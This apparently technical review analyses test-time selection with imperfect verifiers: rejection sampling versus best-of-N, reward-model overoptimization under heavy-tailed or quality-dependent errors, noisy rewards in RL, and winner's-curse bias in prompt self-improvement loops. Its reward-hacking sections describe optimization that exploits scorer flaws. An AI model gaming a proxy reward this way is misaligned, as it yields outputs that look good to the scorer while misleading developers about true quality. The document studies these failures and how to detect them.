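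The strict threshold's extra accuracy depends on having enough attempts. With a limit of four and no fallback, the strict threshold succeeds 45% of the time and the lenient one 58%. The strict one overtakes the lenient one only at eight attempts. Iyengar's planning method produced a similar pattern for SWE-bench Verified, with no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four.

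As the threshold tightens further, accuracy approaches a limit set by the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, written T′(0):

limit = T′(0)·p / (T′(0)·p + 1 − p).

This slope is the ratio of TPR to FPR among the very highest scores. In the example, it is 0.5/0.05 = 10. The limit is therefore 3/3.7, or 0.81, which is the precision of the high grade. If some correct completions outscore every wrong one, the limit is 1.

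Verifier errors similarly cap the accuracy of a generator trained against the verifier. Dorner and colleagues prove this for reinforcement learning that rewards the generator when its completions pass a fixed score threshold and penalizes it for departing from the original model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the trained model's output distribution approaches that of rejection sampling at the same threshold, including its false accepts.

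### Best-of-N on the same curve

Best-of-N has no threshold, so its accuracy depends on the whole curve. Dorner and colleagues derive this accuracy from the probability that the top-scored completion is correct for each possible mix of right and wrong completions, but a shorter derivation gives the same result.

Take one wrong completion, and let F be the share of wrong completions that score at least as high. Another completion scores below it with probability

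ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

The wrong completion wins if all N − 1 others score below it, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). For a randomly chosen wrong completion, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its chance of winning is the integral of ψ(F)^(N−1) over that range. There are N completions, each wrong with probability 1 − p, and the system makes an error when a wrong one wins. Hence

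accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

With a perfect scorer, T(F) is always 1 and the formula reduces to the one for coverage.

For N = 2 the integral involves only the area under the curve. Two completions are both correct with probability p². With probability 2p(1 − p), one is correct and the other wrong, and the scorer then picks the correct one with a probability equal to the AUC. Subtracting the accuracy of a single sample leaves

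gain from a second sample = p(1 − p)(2·AUC − 1).

The three-grade scorer has an AUC of 0.88, so a second sample adds 0.16 to accuracy. The original accept-or-reject verifier has an AUC of 0.85, so a second sample adds 0.15. Although these gains at N = 2 are nearly equal, the accuracy limit is 0.81 with the three-grade scorer and 0.66 with the original verifier. This is one reason early gains don't reliably predict later ones.

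For large N, best-of-N approaches the same limit as rejection sampling. A large batch nearly always contains a completion with a top score, so accuracy depends on what fraction of the top-scoring completions are correct. Whether this beats a random choice among accepted completions depends on the scorer. Iyengar compared the two approaches using Weaver, a combined score built from many weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, the completion with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by LLM judges. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% achieved by checking each completion with one judge call.

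### Why rejection sampling wins at equal average cost

The table compares the two strategies with the three-grade scorer, at the same average number of completions.

| Average completions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-N | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Rejection sampling reaches its limit at 5.4 completions, while best-of-N is still one point short at 16. Best-of-4 always draws four completions, which wastes draws when the first has a high grade and forces it to submit a low-graded completion when all four have low grades. Rejection sampling stops once a completion has a high grade and otherwise keeps drawing. Because some of its runs are much longer than two draws, it gets 55% right with an average of two, even though coverage at exactly two draws is only 51%.

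Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate for the same average compute whenever the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. For a scorer, this means that a completion with a higher score is always at least as likely to be correct.

The proof compares the cut-offs that best-of-N and rejection sampling apply. Best-of-N submits a completion only if it scores higher than the other N − 1, so the cut-off changes from batch to batch. On average, it excludes (N − 1)/N of completions. Rejection sampling that generates the same average number of completions excludes the same share, but its cut-off is fixed. On a concave curve, loosening the cut-off lets in more wrong completions than an equal tightening keeps out, so a varying cut-off produces more errors than a fixed one.

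Concavity also guarantees that best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. In the three-grade example, its accuracy works out to

0.81 − 0.28 × 0.815^N − 0.48 × 0.59^N.

The 0.28 is the drop in precision from high to medium grades, and the 0.48 is the drop from medium to low. Both subtracted terms shrink as N grows, so accuracy rises. If a higher grade had lower precision than the one below it, the corresponding term would change sign and accuracy could eventually fall. Suppose the high grade went to 10% of correct completions and 10% of wrong ones, and the medium grade went to 80% of correct completions and 10% of wrong ones. Best-of-N accuracy would then peak at 0.53 with five completions and fall towards 0.30, the accuracy of a single sample. For right-or-wrong answers, such a decline can occur only if the ROC curve isn't concave.

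### Tests on GSM8K and MATH-500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory by using open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families to write and score answers. The scoring model reasoned about each answer and then rated its correctness from 0 to 10. In some runs, the researchers averaged five ratings to get a finer scale.

They first studied a handful of the GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered incorrectly. For each question, they sampled and scored 1,000 responses, estimated the ROC curve, and used it to predict the accuracy of both strategies. They then simulated the strategies by resampling the same responses. The predictions matched the simulations closely, with errors below one percentage point on one question where Llama-3.2-3B was the generator. This is a good check of the formulas, but only weak evidence that they can forecast accuracy on new data, because the curve and the simulated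 results came from the same 1,000 responses.

With both scoring models, rejection sampling beat best-of-N on that question at equal numbers of samples, even though one of the ROC curves wasn't fully concave. On another question, several scoring models gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to three samples, but their accuracies diverged beyond that.

The proofs apply to one question at a time, so the researchers also ran rejection sampling and best-of-N on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B scored them. Rejection sampling used the same threshold for every question and stopped after 25 attempts, and a question counted as wrong if no answer had passed. Despite these limits, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N when average compute was low, and best-of-N caught up as the number of samples grew. This is better evidence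 for practical use than the single-question tests, though it covers only one generator and two mathematics benchmarks.

### The practical drawbacks of rejection sampling

Despite this advantage, developers use rejection sampling mostly to create training data and much less to answer questions. Dorner and colleagues point to two likely reasons. The first is that a developer can control the number of draws only indirectly, through the threshold. The same threshold requires more draws on hard questions, and the number varies even between runs on the same question. With the strict threshold in the running example, the average is 5.4 draws, but 13% of runs need more than ten.

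Second, rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel. A server can generate all 16 completions of best-of-16 at once, so the user waits only for the slowest. Rejection sampling checks each completion before deciding whether to draw another, so the waiting times add up. It can therefore take much longer than best-of-n even when both generate the same number of completions on average. Dorner and colleagues leave open whether a hybrid could keep most of the reduction in completions.

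When delay matters less, stopping early saves money. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, using their public tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first accepted program had about the same success rate as using the full budget for every problem, and cost 5% to 25% less.

### Limiting how far selection departs from the generator

Selection changes the distribution of answers. In the running example, rejection sampling makes each passing completion 1/0.41 ≈ 2.4 times as likely to be the system's answer, and never submits one that fails. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) study what an imperfect verifier can achieve when this change is limited. They call the limit coverage, a use of the word unrelated to pass@N. The limit, β, caps the average, over submitted answers, of each answer's probability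 under the strategy divided by its probability under the generator. At β = 1, the strategy must leave the generator's distribution unchanged.

They compare each strategy with the best one that stays within the same limit and knows which answers are correct. For the generator and verifier in the running example, their formulas give:

| Limit β | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with the verifier | Shortfall |
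|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 3.3 or more | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

At β = 2, ordinary rejection sampling would break the limit, so the method sometimes submits a completion that failed the check. As the limit loosens, the shortfall first grows, because a strategy with perfect knowledge gains more from the extra freedom than one with a flawed verifier. The shortfall can then shrink, but only if the verifier accepts fewer completions than are correct. The verifier in the running example accepts 41% of completions when only 30% are correct, so its shortfall never shrinks. In either case, the shortfall eventually levels off at one minus the precision.

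With a loose limit, the gain over a single sample is p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)/s. Here TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index, is 0.7, so the gain is again 0.36. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and the measured shortfalls followed the predicted curves. In their tests with Qwen3-1.7B, the imperfect verifier accepted fewer completions than were correct, so under a loose limit rejection sampling needed about eight completions on average, compared with about six with a perfect verifier.

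## When does drawing more samples make the result worse?

With an accept-or-reject verifier, accuracy rises and then levels off as the system draws more completions. When best-of-N ranks completions by numerical score, the true quality of the top-scored completion can peak and then fall, sometimes below that of a single random sample, even though an extra completion never lowers the top score. Researchers call this reward overoptimization, or reward hacking.

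### The rise and fall of true reward

People had often noticed this effect, but measuring it takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced those judgments with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of completions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They ran best-of-N with each proxy and tracked both scores. As N grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell.

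They described the gold score with a simple formula. Its input is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of submitted completions away from the generator's own. For best-of-N it is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

With d for the square root of this number, the average gain in gold score over a single sample is

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since KL grows only with the logarithm of N, doubling d takes many more completions. If the gold score peaks at 16 completions, the formula puts the return to the single-sample level at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still held. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores held up longer.

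Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If they have the same variance, a completion that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average. The score overstates the difference, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so picking the top score doesn't lower expected quality. Gao and colleagues suspected that strong selection instead finds completions unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

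*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies heavy-tailed error as another possible cause. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper considers keeping only completions that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the remaining completions falls back to the average of all completions, because an extremely high score nearly always comes from an extremely large error on an ordinary completion. If the errors instead have a light enough tail and quality has no upper bound, average quality keeps growing.

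Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models and mostly didn't find them. For instance, the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 completions from Llama 7B-chat were roughly Gaussian. The researchers therefore thought the decline in the 2022 experiments more likely came from errors that depend on quality.

### More preference data allows more search

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data used to train the proxies. More data gave better gold scores, but they found no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true quality is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of completions. Whatever selection method the developer uses, the average gain in quality is at most

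σ√(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all possible completions that are relevant to a given prompt. While KL is the smaller of the two terms, more selection can bring more quality. Once KL passes the other term, the data can't support any further gain. For large N, KL is about ln N − 1, so the useful number of completions grows with the amount of data. Together with a matching construction in the paper, the bound implies that it grows somewhere between √M and M.

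To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. The peak gain grew linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a line in ln M and 80.3% for a line in √M. The exact form is therefore uncertain for that proxy, though √(ln M) fit better for the larger ones. Either way, each tenfold increase in data brings only a modest improvement. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the training labels.

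The N at which quality peaks in the earlier curves can therefore differ between reward models of the same kind, because a developer who trains on more comparisons can draw more samples before quality stops improving. The bound explains why improvement stops, but not why quality then falls. For quality to fall, the reward model must give high scores to completions that are worse than those it ranks just below them.

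### Quality at each score rank

Gui and colleagues make that condition exact. They replace each score with its quantile u, the fraction of the generator's completions for the same prompt that score lower. A completion at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of completions at quantile u. The true value of best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

This follows the same reasoning as the earlier formula for best-of-N accuracy. A completion at quantile u wins with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N completions could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has probability density N u^(N−1). At N = 1 the density is uniform, and V(1) is the quality of a random completion. As N grows, the winner is more likely to come from the highest quantiles. At N = 64, 47% of winners come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues credit this approach to *Inference-Time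 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which also derives conditions under which too much selection must reduce quality.

Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time, and a reward model ranks its completions like this:

| Score rank | Share of completions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | 10% |
| Middle | 40% | 60% |
| Bottom | 50% | 10% |

The reward model is good at spotting poor completions, but it gives its highest scores to a group that is mostly wrong. The integral works out to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9^N − 0.5 × 0.5^N, which gives:

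| Completions drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Drawing two or three completions mainly keeps the system from submitting one from the bottom half. A batch of 16 usually contains a completion from the top tenth, and the system submits it.

The smaller the bad group, the larger N can be before best-of-N does worse than a single sample. If the bad group were only the top 1% of scores, and the middle group were a little less accurate to keep the average at 30%, best-of-N would beat a single sample up to N = 70, compared with N = 8 in the table. In general, a defect in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. A reward model can therefore do well on an ordinary benchmark, which averages over all ranks, and still fail at a large N.

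Drawing one more completion changes the result only if it beats the current top score, and then the expected change in quality is the difference in Q between the two ranks. V(N) can therefore fall only if Q(u) falls somewhere, which for right-or-wrong answers means the ROC curve isn't concave. Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) can't have more peaks and troughs than Q(u). If Q rises to one peak and then falls, a developer can stop at the first N where another completion brings no improvement, because later ones won't help either. This rule can fail on a mixture of easy and hard questions because their averaged curve may have several peaks.

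### How the tail of the errors sets the limit

The shape of Q near the top depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Suppose again that the score is quality plus an independent error, with quality 1 for a correct completion and 0 for a wrong one. A correct completion needs an error of s − 1 to reach a score of s, while a wrong one needs the full s. If f is the probability density of the error, then

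odds of being correct at score s = p/(1 − p) × f(s − 1)/f(s).

The table shows this formula's results with p = 0.3 for three kinds of error, all with a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and Student's t, here with 3 degrees of freedom, has heavy tails.

| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% correct | 64% correct | 73% correct |
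| 3 | 84% | 64% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 64% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 64% | 39% |

With Gaussian error, a completion that scores 10 is almost certainly correct, because an error of 9 on a correct completion is far more likely than an error of 10 on an incorrect one. Drawing more samples therefore keeps improving the result, and V(N) approaches the best possible quality. It does so slowly, because the largest of N Gaussian errors grows only in proportion to √(ln N).

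With Laplace error, an error one unit larger is about 4.1 times rarer here, whatever the score. A high score therefore raises the odds by only that factor, and V(N) levels off at 64%.

With heavy-tailed error, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. V(N) rises at first, while the top scores are still moderate, but eventually returns to 30%, the accuracy of a random completion. The N at which it peaks depends mostly on how heavy the tail is. Gui and colleagues calculate that when half the completions are correct, the best N is 11 if the errors follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and 22 to 24 with 5 degrees of freedom. Tripling the size of the errors lowers the peaks but barely changes the N at which they occur.

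These limits assume that quality has an upper bound, which is true of correctness. Gui and colleagues checked them in a simulation where quality was spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. They tested nine kinds of error at six levels of correlation between score and quality, for a total of 54 cases, each run up to N = 512. Quality clearly turned down in 24 cases, kept rising in 20, and reached a plateau or gave an unclear result in 10. The 24 downturns were in all the cases that used the four kinds of error with the heaviest tails. No case with Gaussian or Laplace error had a clear downturn.

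A higher correlation delayed the downturn but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30. A t distribution with a much lighter tail (30 degrees of freedom) showed no downturn by N = 512, although in theory one must eventually come.

### Larger errors on bad completions

Even Gaussian error can do serious harm if its size depends on the quality of the completion. Suppose correct completions have a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and wrong completions have a mean score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With p = 0.3, 59% of completions that score 1 are correct, but only 46% of those that score 2 and 2.5% of those that score 3. Wrong completions score lower on average, but their scores vary so much more that they get nearly all the highest scores.

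Here a random correct completion outscores a random wrong one 81% of the time, so the scorer looks decent if you check only pairwise accuracy. Yet with enough samples, best-of-N submits a wrong answer almost every time. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, with Gaussian errors, the quality of the selected completion approaches the quality level with the largest errors as N grows. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than choosing at random.

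Their simulations showed this too. When errors were largest on the worst completions, quality had started to fall by N = 512 in four of six cases. In the most extreme case, it peaked at N = 4 and then dropped by 1.94. Since the highest possible quality was 1.73, best-of-N must have ended below the average of 0 for a randomly chosen completion. In another of the four, quality fell even though the scorer ordered 83% of pairs correctly. When errors were largest on the best completions, quality kept rising in all six cases.

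A reward model could have this problem if it gives most correct solutions similarly high scores, but gives wrong ones scores that range from very low to very high, depending on how convincing the mistakes look.

### How often real reward models fail this way

Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored them with four open reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, as they normally would, none showed a statistically supported decline by N = 256. Some curves flattened or dipped slightly, but the dips could have been due to chance.

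Drawing more samples clearly reduced accuracy in only one case, when the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored answers to MATH-500 without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by N = 256 (95% interval: 3.2 to 8.8 points). The answers in the top 1% of scores were correct 3.1 points less often than average. With the questions included, the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

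The unusual chat format may partly or wholly explain the decline in the answer-only condition, where the question was missing. In that condition, the answer was put where the reward model normally receives a user's message. When the researchers kept the usual format and replaced the question with the words "Question omitted", the data no longer supported a decline. A simple preference for long answers does not explain the decline, since the top-scored answers in the answer-only condition were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

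For a wider test, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection with 32 completions per prompt from four language models. It covers mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code. With 13 reward models and five tasks there were 65 combinations. In six of them, the top eighth of completions was less accurate than the average completion, and all six were on MBPP+, a version of the MBPP programming tasks with more tests. Four of these failures had strong statistical support:

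| Reward model | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 | Correct–wrong pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points | 54% |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points | 48% |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points | 39% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points | 45% |

Only Eurus-RM-7B shows the classic pattern, in which results improve and then get worse as more samples are drawn. For the other three, any selection by score was worse than submitting a random program. Three of the four ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so a basic accuracy check would have exposed them. No scorer in this collection showed the dangerous combination from the simulations, which is ranking completions well overall but badly at the top. However, 32 completions per prompt is too few to reveal a problem confined to the top 1%.

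The wrong programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include documentation. The result also depended on which model generated the programs. The eighth of programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest was 13 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. A number of samples that is safe with one generator may therefore make the result worse with another.

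### Testing the top scores and capping N

These results suggest labeling some completions to check directly whether the highest-scored ones are better than average. Gui and colleagues tried this on the PPE data. For each combination of reward model and task, they split the prompts in half. On one half, they compared the accuracy of the four top-scored completions per prompt with the accuracy of all 32. If the top four were less accurate, they capped N at whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise they left N at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, because a cap tested on the same prompts used to choose it would look better than it is. They then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

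Over all 65 combinations, the procedure raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points compared with always drawing 32 samples. Nearly all of the gain came from the six bad combinations, where it averaged 9.2 points. A softened rule, which picks a completion at random but favors higher-ranked ones, did about as well on those six. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

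The comparison of top scores also predicted well where a cap would help. A cap brought a statistically clear gain in nine of the 130 half-data tests, eight on code and one on GPQA. Ranking the tests by how badly the top four did separated these nine from the rest with an AUC of 0.98. Ordinary pairwise accuracy reached 0.97, a difference that could easily be chance, but unlike pairwise accuracy, the comparison of top scores also indicates which values of N are at risk. The spread of the top scores, which a developer can measure without labels, did not predict where a cap would help.

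A scorer that passes the test at N = 32 may still fail at N = 1,000. Suppose a scorer's errors are well behaved except on one completion in 10,000, which it scores wildly wrong. At N = 32 this can change accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so no realistic trial would detect it. At N = 10,000, 63% of batches contain at least one such completion. Gui and colleagues prove that however good a scorer's curve looks on a finite pool of completions, another scorer exists whose curve is almost identical up to the pool's size but later returns to the average for a randomly chosen completion. They recommend never extending a rising curve beyond the largest N that the labelled pool can test.

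### Why training tolerates more noise

Scorers also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, where a moderate amount of random error does little damage. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP while randomly reversing all the test results for some groups of completions. Without noise, the trained model scored 0.890 on new problems. Its average score stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, was about 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are rough because there were only 90 test problems. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

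The training algorithm samples a group of completions for each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. It then makes the above-average completions more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Reversing every result in a group reverses the update. If this happens with probability q, the average update is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q times the correct one, ignoring formatting penalties and the algorithm's limit on large changes. At q = 20%, the average update has the same direction as the correct one but 60% of its size. At q = 50%, it is zero. Over many updates, the random variation caused by the reversals largely averages out.

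Best-of-N does no such averaging. It submits one completion, and the wrong completions most likely to be chosen are those whose scores were raised by noise. In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered best-of-32 accuracy by 24 points. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the test results of a random 10% of individual completions during training, the model's best score fell only from 0.900 to 0.864. The tasks differ, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is large. The trained model also answers questions without the noisy verifier, while best-of-N relies on it every time.

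This tolerance depends on the errors being different each time. Plesner and colleagues also trained a model with a small LLM, Qwen3 4B, as a judge that predicted the test results, so the same kinds of mistake could recur throughout training. The model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even as the reward from the judge kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score reached 0.871. They ran each judge only once, but Gao and colleagues also saw the gold score rise and then fall when they trained models against their proxies by reinforcement learning.

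## Why does the score of a selected completion overstate its quality?

Even when extra samples keep improving the result, the winning completion's score overstates its quality. Suppose a scorer's errors average to zero across all completions. A completion gets the top score partly by being good and partly by getting a favorable error, so winning completions' scores are too high on average. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

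Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for decisions in general and coined its name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each value with an independent error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the estimate for the chosen option overstates its value by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the average overstatement is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

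The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. These figures, again for three options, come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had put the disappointment at a gap of 1 at only 0.22:

| Gap between neighboring true values | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Chance of picking the best option | 33% | 73% | 92% | 98% |

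The curse is worst when the options are equally good, which is also when picking the wrong one costs nothing.

### The Gaussian case

For best-of-N, a simple model gives the size of the overstatement. Let each score be quality plus an independent error. Quality varies between completions with variance A, the error has variance B, and both are normally distributed with mean 0. The scores then have variance A + B. Write κ_N for the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's expected score is

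√(A + B) · κ_N.

Among completions with a given score, average quality is A/(A + B) times that score, because quality accounts for that share of the variance. The system picks the winner by score alone, so the same fraction applies to the winner. Its expected quality is therefore

A/√(A + B) · κ_N,

and the difference between the two is the overstatement:

B/√(A + B) · κ_N.

With A = B = 1, this gives:

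| Completions drawn | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ_N | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| Winner's expected score | 0 | 1.46 | 2.50 | 3.31 |
| Winner's expected quality | 0 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |

Here, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real at every N. The overstatement grows slowly with N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that κ_N never exceeds √(2 ln N) and approaches it as N grows.

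Going from 4 completions to 16 raises the score by 1.04 but quality by only 0.52, so a developer who relies on scores will overestimate the benefit of the extra 12 completions by a factor of two. Comparing strategies by score therefore favors those that search more, and can rank two strategies in the wrong order. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the overstatement is worse, because quality eventually falls while the score keeps rising.

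A noisier scorer also produces higher winning scores. If B is 0.25 instead of 1, the winner of 16 completions has an expected score of 1.97 and an expected quality of 1.58. The noisier scorer in the table gives its winner a higher score but selects a worse completion on average, so comparing the two scorers by their winning scores would lead to choosing the wrong one.

B includes only errors that differ between completions of the same question, because raising all their scores equally doesn't change the ranking. The model also assumes that scores and quality are in the same units, so a developer would first have to calibrate a reward model whose scores have no absolute meaning.

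Gao and colleagues use the same model to interpret their experiments with gold and proxy reward models. The proxy score rose roughly linearly with d, their measure of how far selection had moved the completions from the generator's usual output. The gold score started with a slope of α. They suggest that the gap between the two slopes is the part of the proxy's rise that comes from selecting on noise.

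### A second curse when choosing the strategy

The winner's curse can occur again when a developer tries several strategies on a set of questions and picks the one that does best. This happens even if the labels are perfect, because the set of questions will favor some strategies by chance.

Suppose four strategies all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the developer tests each on its own 16 questions. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 12 points. Multiplying that error by κ_4 and adding the result to 60% gives about 73%, the expected measured accuracy of the best of the four. With 256 questions each, this falls to about 63%. Testing all the strategies on the same questions reduces the problem, because an easy set raises every strategy's result.

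Testing on more questions reduces this second overstatement but not the first. In the example with A = B = 1, the average reward-model score of the completions chosen by best-of-16 is 1.25 higher than their average quality, whether the test has 16 questions or 16,000.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the second curse for prompts. They searched for good prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, and compared each winning prompt's score with a reference value calculated from held-out questions. On average, the winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points higher, depending on the subject and search method. Some of that difference isn't luck, because the reference value spreads the selection over several prompts instead of always taking the top one. With random search, the winner's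 score led to the same conclusion as the reference value about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 36 of 88 comparisons.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied what happens when a system repeats this kind of choice many times. In each of the 20 rounds of their main experiment, a Qwen2.5 model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The system tested the new versions on the same small selection set every round and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 questions held out from selection.

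The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. Hu and Tang preregistered their hypotheses and ran each setting eight times. The table gives average results in percentage points. "Excess" is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, and "real gain" is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the original instruction.

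| Setting | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B model | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The system graded answers by matching them against known correct ones, so the noise came from having few test items rather than from scoring errors. On Banking77, selection scores with 16 items rose by 12.5 points even though the instructions hadn't improved.

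With 16 items, the excess grew from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting any head start the original instruction had on the same items. Greedy acceptance adds to the bias because it keeps a change only if the measured gain is positive. If a new instruction is worse than the current one by one standard error, the system accepts it only when the measurement error in its favor is larger than that loss. The expected error is zero before the test, but such changes, when accepted, look better than they are by 1.53 standard errors on average.

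Hu and Tang compared the predictions of a Gaussian model that includes this effect with the overstatement measured for changes accepted in the first round, before any reuse of the selection set. With 16 items, the overstatement averaged 9.1 points and the model predicted 9.0. The model was less accurate in individual settings, such as Banking77, where the overstatement was 12.9 points and the model predicted 7.0.

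They found the same problem in GEPA, a program that evolves prompts and selects them on a validation set. With 16 validation items, its validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points while held-out accuracy rose by 19.2. On Banking77, the validation score rose by 18.8 points and held-out accuracy by 1.2. With a larger validation set, GEPA's scores overstated its gains much less, but the prompts it found were not detectably better. The smaller set had let it try many more prompts on the same budget.

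### Shrinking scores toward the mean

One correction is to move each score toward the average:

shrunk score = average + A/(A + B) × (score − average).

In the example with A = B = 1, this halves the winner's expected score at N = 16 from 2.50 to 1.25, which is its expected quality. Smith and Winkler recommend a general version of this, in which the analyst, before choosing, uses Bayes' rule to combine the estimates with a prior, a distribution describing how much the true values are likely to vary.

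If every score is equally reliable, shrinkage corrects the estimated values without changing the ranking. If some scores are more reliable than others, it can change the ranking too. Suppose the accuracies of similar strategies average around 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. One strategy gets 70% on 400 questions and another gets 74% on 25. Shrinkage toward 60% moves the first to 68% and the second to 63%, so the first is probably better.

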